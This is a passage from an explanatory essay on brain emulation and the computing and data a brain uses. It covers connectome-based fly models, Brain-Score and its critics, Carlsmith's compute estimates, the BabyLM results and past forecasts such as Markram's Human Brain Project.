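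The second and third reviewers thought the worm's circuit might have helped. Worms crawl by bending their bodies rhythmically, and walking is rhythmic too, so training could have adapted a rhythm from the worm's circuit to the fly's legs. The third reviewer suspected that this would be harder with other behaviours, such as navigating by sight. The first reviewer cautioned that copying a short stretch of movement may be easy for any flexible model.

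These objections weaken the explanation for the sphinx's success more than they weaken the warning. Even if the worm's brain supplied a useful rhythm, it is not a fly's brain, so a realistic walk cannot confirm that a model has the right brain. An earlier project also suggests that the sphinx's body can walk without wiring from any animal. According to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, researchers there built that body and made it walk and fly using an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. The missing controls could have shown whether the worm's wiring helped or hindered the training.

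The sphinx doesn't exactly imitate Eon's fly either. The Transmitter reported that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the fly's parts, but Eon Systems described links chosen by hand and controllers trained to imitate flies. A trained component produced the walking in both the sphinx and the fly.

### Whether real wiring helps

Another team did compare real wiring with shuffled and random wiring. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the fly connectome as the fixed core of a trainable network, the Fly-connectomic Graph Model or FlyGM. Its neurons don't fire spikes. Each has a state made up of 32 numbers, which the program updates by the rule

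new state = f(weighted sum of the inputs, the neuron's own trained numbers)

The weights in the sum come from the number of synapses and whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits. Training sets everything else, including the function f, each neuron's own numbers, and the networks that carry signals to and from the body. FlyGM first learned to copy an existing controller and then improved through reinforcement learning.

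For comparison, the researchers trained a "rewired" network, in which each neuron kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections but was connected to different neurons. They also trained a random network with the same number of neurons and connections, and a standard layered network that was not based on an animal's wiring. The table gives the average error in the simulated fly's orientation, in degrees, at a walking speed of 3 centimetres per second.

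| Network | Walking straight | Turning at 4 radians per second | Turning at 7 radians per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random, all connections equal | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Standard layered network | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

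The real wiring did best in every column, and it also learned to copy the existing controller in fewer training steps. Jin and colleagues emphasise the sharpest turn, where FlyGM's error of 8.29 degrees is 39% lower than the rewired network's 13.55. But FlyGM also used synapse counts and signs, which the rewired network lacked. With all connections equal in both networks, the real wiring's error is 11.00 degrees, only 19% lower than the rewired network's. The researchers didn't test a rewired network with realistic connection strengths, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain depends on having each strength in the right place.

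The trained values for each neuron also mattered. When the researchers gave all neurons of the same broad class the same values and made all connections equal, the error on the sharpest turn was 13.43 degrees, almost the same as the rewired network's.

FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory, the assumption that made some of the 2024 fly model's predictions wrong. It still steers well, perhaps because training compensated for the error. As with the sphinx, walking well doesn't show that the model's internal signals match those of a real fly.

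The task did not require a connectome either, since the controller that FlyGM first copied was a standard layered network, with four layers of 512 units, much like the one in the bottom row of the table. The result supports the more modest claim that a network with a fly's wiring learns to control a fly's body in fewer steps and ends up steering more accurately. This is encouraging for supporters of NeuroAI, who hope that evolved structure gives a network a better start. However, FlyGM needs more time and memory for each step than a standard network does.

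Jin and colleagues also found that the trained model's sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity, whereas those in the random network all behaved similarly. They say the patterns are consistent with recordings from flies, but they did not compare individual neurons in the model with those in a real fly.

In September 2026, members of the public began running their own experiments with a male fly's wiring map, which Berg and colleagues had described the year before. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) reports simulated flies that solved a Rubik's Cube, danced to "YMCA" and parked a car after hundreds of failed attempts. A fly that played the shooting game *Doom* had killed one enemy.

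Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not run a full loop from sensing to moving. The maker of a fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said the fly had trained too heavily on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Other people had put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome or trained the connectome's own connections, which Mineault thought made the wiring "beside the point". He was more hopeful about the map itself because it includes the nerve cord, which may eventually let researchers connect a simulated brain to a body through the fly's own wiring instead of a trained controller.

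### Networks trained to predict neurons

Researchers can also combine the methods by training a network to reproduce a brain's activity instead of an animal's movements. Simeon and others did this with the worm. Wang, Fahey and colleagues did it on a much larger scale with mice in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, which *Nature* published in 2025.

Researchers recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films and trained a network to predict each neuron's response. The network takes in the film, where the mouse is looking, and what it is doing, such as running. A large central part, which all the mice share, picks out features of the film, and a small final part combines those features differently for each neuron. To model a new mouse, the researchers could keep the shared part and train only what was specific to that animal, so they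 needed far fewer recordings.

The network had learned from natural films, but it also predicted responses to artificial images such as moving dots and noise patterns. A model that had only memorised typical responses would probably have failed at this. The researchers then applied the network to the mouse in the MICrONS project, whose visual cortex had been both recorded and mapped. From what the model had learned about each neuron's responses, they could predict something about the neuron's cell type, dendrite shape and connections, although nobody had trained the model on anatomy.

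The model predicts well, but it isn't a copy of the cortex. Its internal units don't correspond to neurons, so if a researcher destroyed a group of cells in the mouse, the model would have no matching part to remove. It made predictions about the wiring but wasn't built from it. It also covers only vision and doesn't control a body. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, it is a simulation of part of the brain, not an emulation.

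### Brain-Score and its critics

Some networks predict neurons' responses well without being trained on brain recordings. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and others reported that networks trained to recognise objects could predict how neurons in the monkey visual system respond. They also found that networks that were better at the task tended to make better predictions. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf, DiCarlo and others turned such comparisons into a public ranking called Brain-Score.

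To score a network, researchers show it pictures that monkeys have already seen while electrodes recorded their neurons. They then look for the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches each neuron:

predicted response = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + bₙuₙ

The u's are the activities of the network's units, and the b's are weights that the researchers fit on some of the pictures. They test the prediction on the rest and allow for noise in the recordings, since a neuron responds a little differently each time to the same picture. Other parts of the ranking compare the network's mistakes with those of people or monkeys.

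Supporters think high scores mean that the network and the brain solve the problem in similar ways. If recognising objects has only a few good solutions, evolution and training may both have found one. That would help explain how machine learning could produce something brain-like without being based on knowledge of the brain.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues disputed this in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2023). They argued that a network can predict a neuron's activity for the wrong reasons, because features tend to occur together in ordinary photographs. For instance, a network that responds to a cat's fur could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to a cat's shape, and photographs of ordinary cats would not reveal the difference because they show both.

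The way to find out is to change one feature at a time, as psychologists do. When Robert Geirhos and others showed people and networks a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, people mostly classified it as a cat, while standard networks tended to classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues wrote that high-scoring networks explain almost none of the findings from psychological experiments on vision. Supporters of the ranking, including DiCarlo, replied that these networks are among the few models that can make a prediction for any given image, and that critics could add their experiments to the tests.

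More recent work gives each side some support. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf trained hundreds of vision networks of different sizes. As the networks got larger, their choices kept getting closer to those of people and monkeys, but their match to the neurons levelled off. So even results from a founder of Brain-Score show that similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar internal activity.

Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues tested similar claims about language models in 2024. In a dataset that other researchers had often used, brain activity at one moment resembled activity a moment later. When researchers divided the moments at random between fitting and testing, a simple measure of how close together two moments were predicted brain activity better than a language model did. The language models' high scores had come partly from the way researchers split the data. The simple measure showed how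 much of the score could be achieved without a brain-like model, as a random network would have done for the sphinx.

### How to tell an emulation from an imitation

One of the sphinx's reviewers asked how its makers would have known that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly. Watching it walk would not have been enough. These tests would tell them more:

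| Test | What an emulation should do | What an imitation may do |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the brain model with a shuffled one, and train its link to the body again | Do clearly worse with the shuffled brain | Do about as well |
| Compare activity inside the model with recordings | Match neuron by neuron, during tasks and at rest | Match only in what it was trained to produce |
| Silence or switch on the same neuron in the model and the animal | Change in the same way as the animal | Change differently, or have no such neuron |
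| Put it in a situation that nobody used to build it | Behave as the animal does | Fail, or behave in some other plausible way |
| Check for something that one animal had learned | Behave as that individual would | Behave like an average animal |

The replacement test works best when little or nothing between brain and body is trainable. If a trained link is flexible enough, it can compensate for a shuffled brain, and we would then learn nothing about the original. Avoiding a trained link in the fly would mean simulating the nerve cord and working out which muscle each motor neuron moves. Brunton and colleagues say much of that work remains to be done.

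To compare internal activity, researchers could start with the fly's compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns. Preserving Hope asked whether Eon's model had this patch. If the patch appeared in a model that nobody had trained to produce it, that would be good evidence that the wiring was working as it does in the animal, because a controller can steer a fly without one. The match doesn't have to be perfect, because two flies also differ. Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model should match a brain as closely as one animal's brain matches another's.

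Marder showed that different circuit settings can produce the same activity, so researchers also need to test a model by interfering with the neurons. The 2024 fly model has been tested this way more than any other, though only for feeding and grooming.

The hardest test is whether a model reproduces an individual's memory. Researchers would have to train an animal, record what it had learned, preserve and map its brain, and then find the same learned behaviour in the model without having built it in. They would also have to determine the strength of synapses from preserved tissue, which nobody can yet do reliably for a whole brain.

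## How much computing and data a brain uses

Even a perfect test for emulations would not tell us how much of a brain's biology a machine needs to be intelligent. An artificial unit adds up its inputs and applies one fixed rule to the total. If a living neuron computes much more than that, AI is further behind the brain than comparing the number of units with the number of neurons suggests. But if most of a neuron's machinery only keeps the cell alive and maintains its connections, engineers can leave it out, and existing computers may already be fast enough.

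### Estimating the brain's computing power

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate how much computing would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, did the work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He consulted more than 30 experts, including Marder, Kording, Jonas, Zador and Marblestone.

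The method he trusted most was to count the signals that pass between cells. He reasoned that a process inside a neuron affects what a person does only if it changes what that neuron sends to other cells. A model therefore has to reproduce the signals but not everything that produces them. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, spikes reach synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. The simplest model handles each arrival with one addition, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations to cover complications such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades:

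low end: 10¹³ arrivals × 1 operation = 10¹³ FLOP per second

high end: 10¹⁵ arrivals × 100 operations = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Calculating when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computing. One simple spiking model needs 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole brain, while the Hodgkin-Huxley equations need about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith guessed that learning would fall within the same range, but he called it one of the largest uncertainties.

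The result depends heavily on the firing rate. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith chose a much lower rate partly because the neuroscientist Peter Lennie had calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

Carlsmith's second method starts with a program that does the job of one part of the brain. An image classifier needs about 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, which makes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. If a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and this is 1% of what the visual cortex does, the visual cortex would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. Nobody has measured the factor of 100 or the 1% share of the visual cortex's work, and other choices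 gave Carlsmith estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Networks trained to imitate the retina gave still higher figures, up to 10²⁰.

The third method sets a ceiling, using Landauer's principle, a result from physics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least 0.69kT of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

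20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can do the work of one such step, no more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second are needed. Carlsmith found both assumptions plausible but not certain. His fourth method compares how much information brains and computers move. Its figures range from 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷, but he had not checked them closely and gave them little weight.

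He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he added that he found the reasons for going below his main range more convincing than those for going above it.

These figures estimate how much computing would be enough, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. He also assumes in all his figures that someone has the right software.

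### What the experts disagreed about

Zador thought that integrate-and-fire models, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes to how the brain processes information. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, doubted that such simple models would be enough. He preferred to plan for the worst case until somebody showed what could safely be left out.

The experts also disagreed about how much computing learning requires. Several thought it would need between one and 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. Kording argued for a higher figure because the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and it has far more channels than synapses. Jonas had not heard a convincing argument for any limit on how much information a single neuron can store.

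Another disagreement concerned randomness in synapses. When a spike arrives, a synapse sometimes releases no neurotransmitter. Most models ignore these failures, but Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, thought it was an open question whether the brain controls them in complicated ways. In the answers that Cashin-Garbutt and Kim collected, Julia Harris of the Francis Crick Institute mentioned release failures while discussing how the brain does so much with so little energy. Software can ignore the failures if they only save energy, but De Schutter told Carlsmith that nobody had proved this is all they do.

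Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. Some experts start from simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary. Others start from the full biology and ask for evidence that a simplification loses nothing. Neither side can produce the evidence the other wants, because nobody knows what most brain circuits do. Carlsmith also warned that his experts were not a representative sample, and that those willing to talk to him probably leaned towards low estimates.

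### Simulating the chemistry

Estimates for simulating a brain's chemistry are far higher. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave these rough figures for running a human brain in real time:

| What the simulation follows | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| The cell's small molecules (its metabolome) | 10²⁵ |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
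| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll by Sandberg and Bostrom at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected that the level of detail needed would be somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome. Simulating the metabolome would take about ten million times as much computing as simulating spiking neurons.

The bottom three rows show how much computing it takes to simulate every part of a brain, which can be much more than the brain does. The metabolome figure is over 1,000 times Carlsmith's physical upper limit for the brain. Similarly, simulating every transistor in a chip takes far more arithmetic than the chip performs, because most of what a transistor does has no effect on the answer. Carlsmith notes that methods like his substantially overestimate a computer's speed when applied to its parts.

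An emulation might still need some of this chemistry, but a machine that only has to match people's abilities might not.

### A lifetime of thinking and one training run

A brain's speed can be compared with the computing that goes into training an AI system. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second a brain would perform

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

by the age of 30. By September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI, a research organisation, had published an estimate had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is some 500 lifetimes of this length. The answer changes enormously with the assumed speed:

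| Assumed speed of a brain (FLOP per second) | FLOP in 30 years | Brain time equal to the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³, the low end of Carlsmith's main range | 10²² | 50,000 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁵, his central figure | 10²⁴ | 500 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁷, the high end | 10²⁶ | 5 lifetimes |
| 10²¹, which he thought was probably more than enough | 10³⁰ | About 6 days |
| 10²⁵, for the metabolome | 10³⁴ | 50 seconds |

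If the brain's speed is anywhere in Carlsmith's main range, engineers have already put more computing into one system than a person's brain uses in growing up and mastering a profession. Those systems still lack some human abilities, such as learning steadily from experience. So either the brain learns far more from each operation than present methods do, or its true speed is well above Carlsmith's range, but the comparison can't show which.

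It also leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth. It doesn't show how much computing AGI will take to train, because training a system takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

Counting operations also leaves out memory. If each synapse stores about one byte, a brain holds 100 to 1,000 terabytes. In 2020, storing that much would have taken the built-in memory of 3,000 to 30,000 Nvidia V100 chips, although ten of them could perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain now run short of memory and fast links between chips before they run short of processing speed.

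### Imitating one neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure the complexity of a single neuron in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They began with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron in the cortex. They fed random spikes into its synapses, recorded when it fired, and trained artificial networks to predict the firing to the millisecond.

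Small networks failed, but Carlsmith, who used the 2020 preprint, describes a successful one with seven layers, each with 128 channels (sets of units that detect the same pattern at different moments). Given one moment when the model cell fired and one when it didn't, the network correctly distinguished them about 99% of the time. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage.

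Most of the difficulty came from one kind of synaptic receptor, the NMDA receptor. It lets in more current when its part of the dendrite is already active, so inputs that arrive close together can have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread out. When the researchers removed this effect, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of the cell's activity, and each step counts as two FLOP. For the whole brain, that makes

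10⁷ × 2 × 1,000 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second

or two million times Carlsmith's central figure. If this is what a brain really needs, the largest training run in Epoch's estimates amounts to about three days of one person's thinking.

That figure is only an upper limit, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves expected that a smaller network might work. Spieler and colleagues (2023) found one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. Their model, which has slowly fading memories and a simple version of dendrites, matched the same cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had needed millions. Much of the apparent complexity therefore came from using a kind of network poorly suited to the task.

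Something that takes a large network to predict also isn't necessarily a powerful computer. Carlsmith points out that forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but nobody could use the hurricane to do a supercomputer's work. Some of the detail the network had to reproduce, such as the exact millisecond of each spike, may not affect what a person perceives or decides.

The experiment may also have missed some of a neuron's complexity, because the researchers copied a computer model rather than a living cell. A real neuron changes its synapses and responds to chemicals that the model lacks. Researchers can't yet run the same test on real data because they can't record all the inputs that reach a neuron's dendrites in a living animal.

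Modeling dendrites does not necessarily add much computing. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a rule that takes ten operations, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own ten-operation rule. The branches take 1,100 operations, and the cell body takes another 20 to combine their results. The total of 1,120 is only 11% higher, although the neuron can now respond to combinations of inputs that the point neuron would miss. But Carlsmith warns that if the program has to update every branch each millisecond, even when no spike arrives, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could multiply his estimate by 100 or 1,000.

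### Whether engineers can leave out cell biology

In his answer to Cashin-Garbutt and Kim, André Fenton objected that changes in a cell's genes and proteins add "noise and latent variables", meaning hidden conditions that affect how the cell behaves. Their effects are hard to predict, but he thinks they depend on what the person has experienced. If so, the brain stores its past in more than its synapses, and a network of weights leaves some of it out.

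Some findings support him. Mu and colleagues found in 2019 that zebrafish astrocytes, which are not neurons, accumulate evidence that the fish's efforts are failing. When enough evidence has accumulated, the fish changes its behaviour. A model with only neurons would leave out this process.

Yet a programmer could reproduce what the astrocytes do in a line or two of code that adds one for each failure and stops at a limit. Much of a cell's other machinery may be just as easy to reproduce in software. For example, a synapse needs elaborate chemistry to hold its strength steady for years while its molecules wear out and are replaced, whereas a computer can store that strength as a number.

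Marblestone also leans towards simplicity. He told Carlsmith that the first synapses in evolution probably did very simple jobs, which suggests that evolution built complicated brains by combining simple parts. He also separated the brain's fast, real-time computing from slower processes such as neuropeptide signalling, but granted that there might be enough slow processes to add up to a lot of computing.

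They might still fit within Carlsmith's range. The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla has suggested that chemical reactions in a neuron amount to about a million computations a second. For 10¹¹ neurons, that makes 10¹⁷ a second, the top of the range. So even if Fenton is right that this biology matters, AGI might not need faster computers. For an emulation, the harder problem would be finding out which chemical changes affect behaviour, and how.

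Extra detail in synapses may be useful to engineers. Current AI is bad at learning new things without losing what it has already learned. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed in 2016 that a synapse can do this because it contains several linked quantities, some that change quickly and some slowly. When Kaplanis and others added 30 such quantities to every connection of a learning program, it took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

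### The words a child hears

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. The leading AI companies no longer say how much text they use, but Alibaba reported that it trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times what the child hears. But the models learned much more than a child's language, including computer code and more than 100 human languages.

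The yearly BabyLM Challenge tests how much a model can learn from 100 million words or fewer. In the first round, in 2023, the best entries scored higher on the competition's own tests than models trained on trillions of words. These tests mostly cover grammar and basic language skills. According to Hu and colleagues' *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the next round's winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. Entries that used more computing also tended to do better, so engineers can partly make up for a lack of text with more computing. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited entries to ten passes over the data.

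Language models can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from a small amount of text. But no BabyLM entry comes close to a 13-year-old's general knowledge or reasoning, and people get much of both from sources other than words.

The winning combination resembles Marblestone's suggestion to Patel that any area of the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as a sound from a sight or the middle of a sentence from both ends. A language model mostly predicts what comes next. A system that learned to make all these predictions could learn more from each experience, which might explain some of the brain's advantage. Marblestone stressed that nobody knows whether the cortex works this way, and one competition result is weak evidence that it does.

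People who think the comparison with children is unfair point out that children also receive visual data. By one estimate that Carlsmith mentions, the retina sends about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, a second. At that rate, a child awake for 12 hours a day would receive about 160 terabytes of raw data by the age of four. That is slightly more than Qwen3's training text, which comes to about 144 terabytes at four bytes per token.

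A child learns less than the raw volume of visual data suggests, because one second of vision is usually much like the next. Blind children also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be the main reason people need so few words to learn a language. Adding images to the training data hasn't helped models much so far either. In the 2024 competition's track for models that learned from both text and images, no entry beat the organisers' own baseline models.

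Children also choose what they experience. A toddler who wonders whether a cup will break can drop it, and one who gets a word wrong may be corrected. A model trained only on text can't run such tests. Reinforcement learning gives models some of this experience, and the 2025 BabyLM round added a track in which models can learn from exchanges with a teacher.

Evolution also did some of the training, but only as much as fits in a genome. Knowledge of objects may be one example. Marblestone told Patel about a project, based on work by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, to build vision systems that start by assuming that objects are bounded by surfaces and that near objects hide far ones. If such systems learn from much less data, that would suggest that the brain's efficiency comes partly from good starting assumptions, which engineers can copy without copying neurons.

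Machine learning's need for large amounts of data delays AGI only for tasks where data is scarce, such as running a company or raising a child, where each attempt takes years. A machine learning these tasks would need to come closer to the human ability to learn from few examples.

### Energy

A fair comparison of energy use is between a working brain and a working computer. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, 35 times the brain's 20 watts. If the brain's work takes only 10¹³ FLOP per second, the chip could do it with 7 watts, less than the brain uses. If it takes 10¹⁷, the work would need 100 of these chips, drawing 70,000 watts. Whether the brain is more efficient therefore depends on how much computation it does, which is uncertain. These figures also leave out cooling and the extra chips needed for memory.

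A brain learns with far less energy than a large AI model. It uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years, while a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would use about 97 million kilowatt-hours even if every chip ran at full speed. That is as much as about 18,000 brains use in 30 years. But a company can copy the trained model as often as it likes, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

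### Results that would change the estimates

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training one living cortical neuron to do something that normally takes a deep network, such as telling handwritten digits apart. Success could show that single neurons are powerful computers, and would be strong evidence that Carlsmith's range is too low. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that the experiment would work.

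Fenton's view would gain support if models of a fly or fish kept failing at the same behaviours until researchers added gene activity or neuropeptides. It would lose support if a simulated fly made of point neurons, with simple rules for changing its synapses, learned and remembered as real flies do.

A model that learned from 100 million words and then reasoned as well as a 13-year-old would show that ordinary artificial neurons can match the brain's data efficiency. If years of entries to the BabyLM competition improved on grammar but not on reasoning, even when the models also learned from pictures and a teacher, it would be more likely that the brain learns in a way engineers have not found.

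## How earlier forecasts about brains and machines turned out

Nobody has those results yet, so anyone who wants a date for AGI has to rely on somebody's judgement. Old forecasts help show whose judgement is good, because some named years that have now passed and others named years that are close. They aren't a fair sample, since people remember bold predictions and forget cautious ones. But they come from scientists who simulate brains, enthusiasts who expected AGI early, and sceptics, and people in all three groups have made mistakes.

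### A human brain in ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate brain tissue in great biological detail. At a TED conference in 2009, he said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years". Sejnowski (2010), a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, quoted the forecast in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* He thought early results from reverse-engineering the brain within the decade were "increasingly plausible". Nobody had built a working human brain by 2019, when the ten years ended, and nobody has since.

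In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation with about as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex. TechNewsWorld put it at 4.5% of the scale of a human cortex, or roughly a billion neurons. In an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer, Markram called Modha's paper a "hoax" and a "scam". His scientific objection was that Modha had used point neurons, which lack the branches and detailed ion channels that Markram's own model included. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), a digest of a newspaper report, quotes him as saying that such neurons leave out 99.999% of the brain.

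Modha had claimed less than the headlines suggested. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he told every journalist who interviewed him that he had built a "cat-scale" simulation, not a cat brain. The work won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing. His team had spread the simulation almost perfectly evenly over 147,000 processors, which was difficult regardless of how closely it resembled a cat's brain. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work because it wanted electronics that borrow from the brain, whereas Markram wanted to study brain diseases and, one day, build a conscious machine that would talk back to him.

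Sejnowski pointed out that both models lacked senses and muscles, and that their activity looked much more like sleep or epilepsy than like anything a waking cat does. The journalist John Horgan agreed in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, comparing both simulations to the plastic brains neuroscientists keep on their desks.

Markram criticized simple model neurons, but later work has had some success with them. In 2009 IEEE Spectrum said that nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water. Fifteen years later, Shiu and colleagues did roughly that, using point neurons and the real wiring of a fly's brain. Neither Markram nor Modha had a complete wiring map of any mammal's brain.

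Modha expected the largest supercomputer to simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019. He told TechNewsWorld that a simulation on the scale of the human cortex would need an exaflop (10¹⁸ FLOP per second) and four petabytes of memory. No machine on the official list of the fastest supercomputers passed an exaflop until 2022, so he was at least three years early. Markram's error is much larger. In 2026, the Allen Institute estimated that a human emulation was still a few decades away, which is longer than Markram had allowed in 2009.

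### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with Markram as its director. He said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Scientific American's reprint of a 2023 *Nature* article. That moved his deadline from 2019 to 2023. The project was supposed to get €1 billion but received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. It employed about 500 scientists.

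In 2014, within a year of the Human Brain Project's start, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of its research on cognitive neuroscience, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists then signed an open letter to the European Commission. They said the project was badly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific course, and urged the commission to reconsider the project's purpose. A committee of independent specialists recommended clearer goals and the return of cognitive neuroscience, and in February 2015 the project's board replaced the executive committee with a larger group.

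When the project ended in September 2023, it had not simulated a human brain. It had produced:

- a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain structures, which researchers used to identify six previously unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex
- a detailed map of one part of the hippocampus, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses
- models of individual patients' brains, built from scans, and a trial with 356 people in 11 French hospitals to test whether such models help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start
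- EBRAINS, an online platform where scientists share data and run simulations.

Opinions of the project as a whole differ. A panel of experts that assessed it for the European Commission was strongly positive, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, but EBRAINS is the project's successor and chose which passages to quote. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who belonged to the project, told *Nature*, "I don’t see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, a physicist who signed the 2014 letter and left the project, had expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough and didn't see one.

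Markram's project may have been good for neuroscience, but its forecast was wrong. Most of the people who rightly doubted his goal in 2013 were neuroscientists.

### Blue Brain's mouse and Eon's

The Blue Brain Project, which the Swiss government funded separately, closed at the end of 2024. Its announcement, *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, says the team can now build model mouse brains semi-automatically, with detailed neurons in most regions and simplified ones in regions scientists know less about. These models represent an average mouse rather than a particular animal.

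The Blue Brain Project's results are impressive engineering. Its *Timeline and Achievements* lists a 2023 model of part of a young rat's cortex, with more than 4 million detailed neurons and 14 billion connections. In 2019 the team worked out rules for how neurons connect across a mouse's neocortex and used them to generate a plausible wiring pattern with 10 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. The project's *Press Resources* later gave totals of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses modelled. The synapse total is the same as in the wiring pattern for the neocortex alone, so the two totals probably don't describe one working model of a whole brain.

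By the end, the project considered its mission complete because it had developed "all the main algorithms" for building digital copies of brains. Developing those algorithms is much easier than building a digital human brain. It is also hard for outsiders to verify, because a team can have every tool for building a mouse brain and still not know whether the result would behave like a mouse.

Eon Systems has made a similar promise. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028. Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that photographing a mouse's brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years of continuous work. Proofreading the map by hand would then cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Eon's method may be faster. Untapped Ventures, which has invested in Eon,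 says the company uses expansion microscopy, but nobody has yet mapped an entire brain that way, and an emulation needs more than a map. Eon could still meet its deadline, but it will probably miss it unless it counts something much looser than a faithful copy, as it did with the fly.

### Ray Kurzweil's dates

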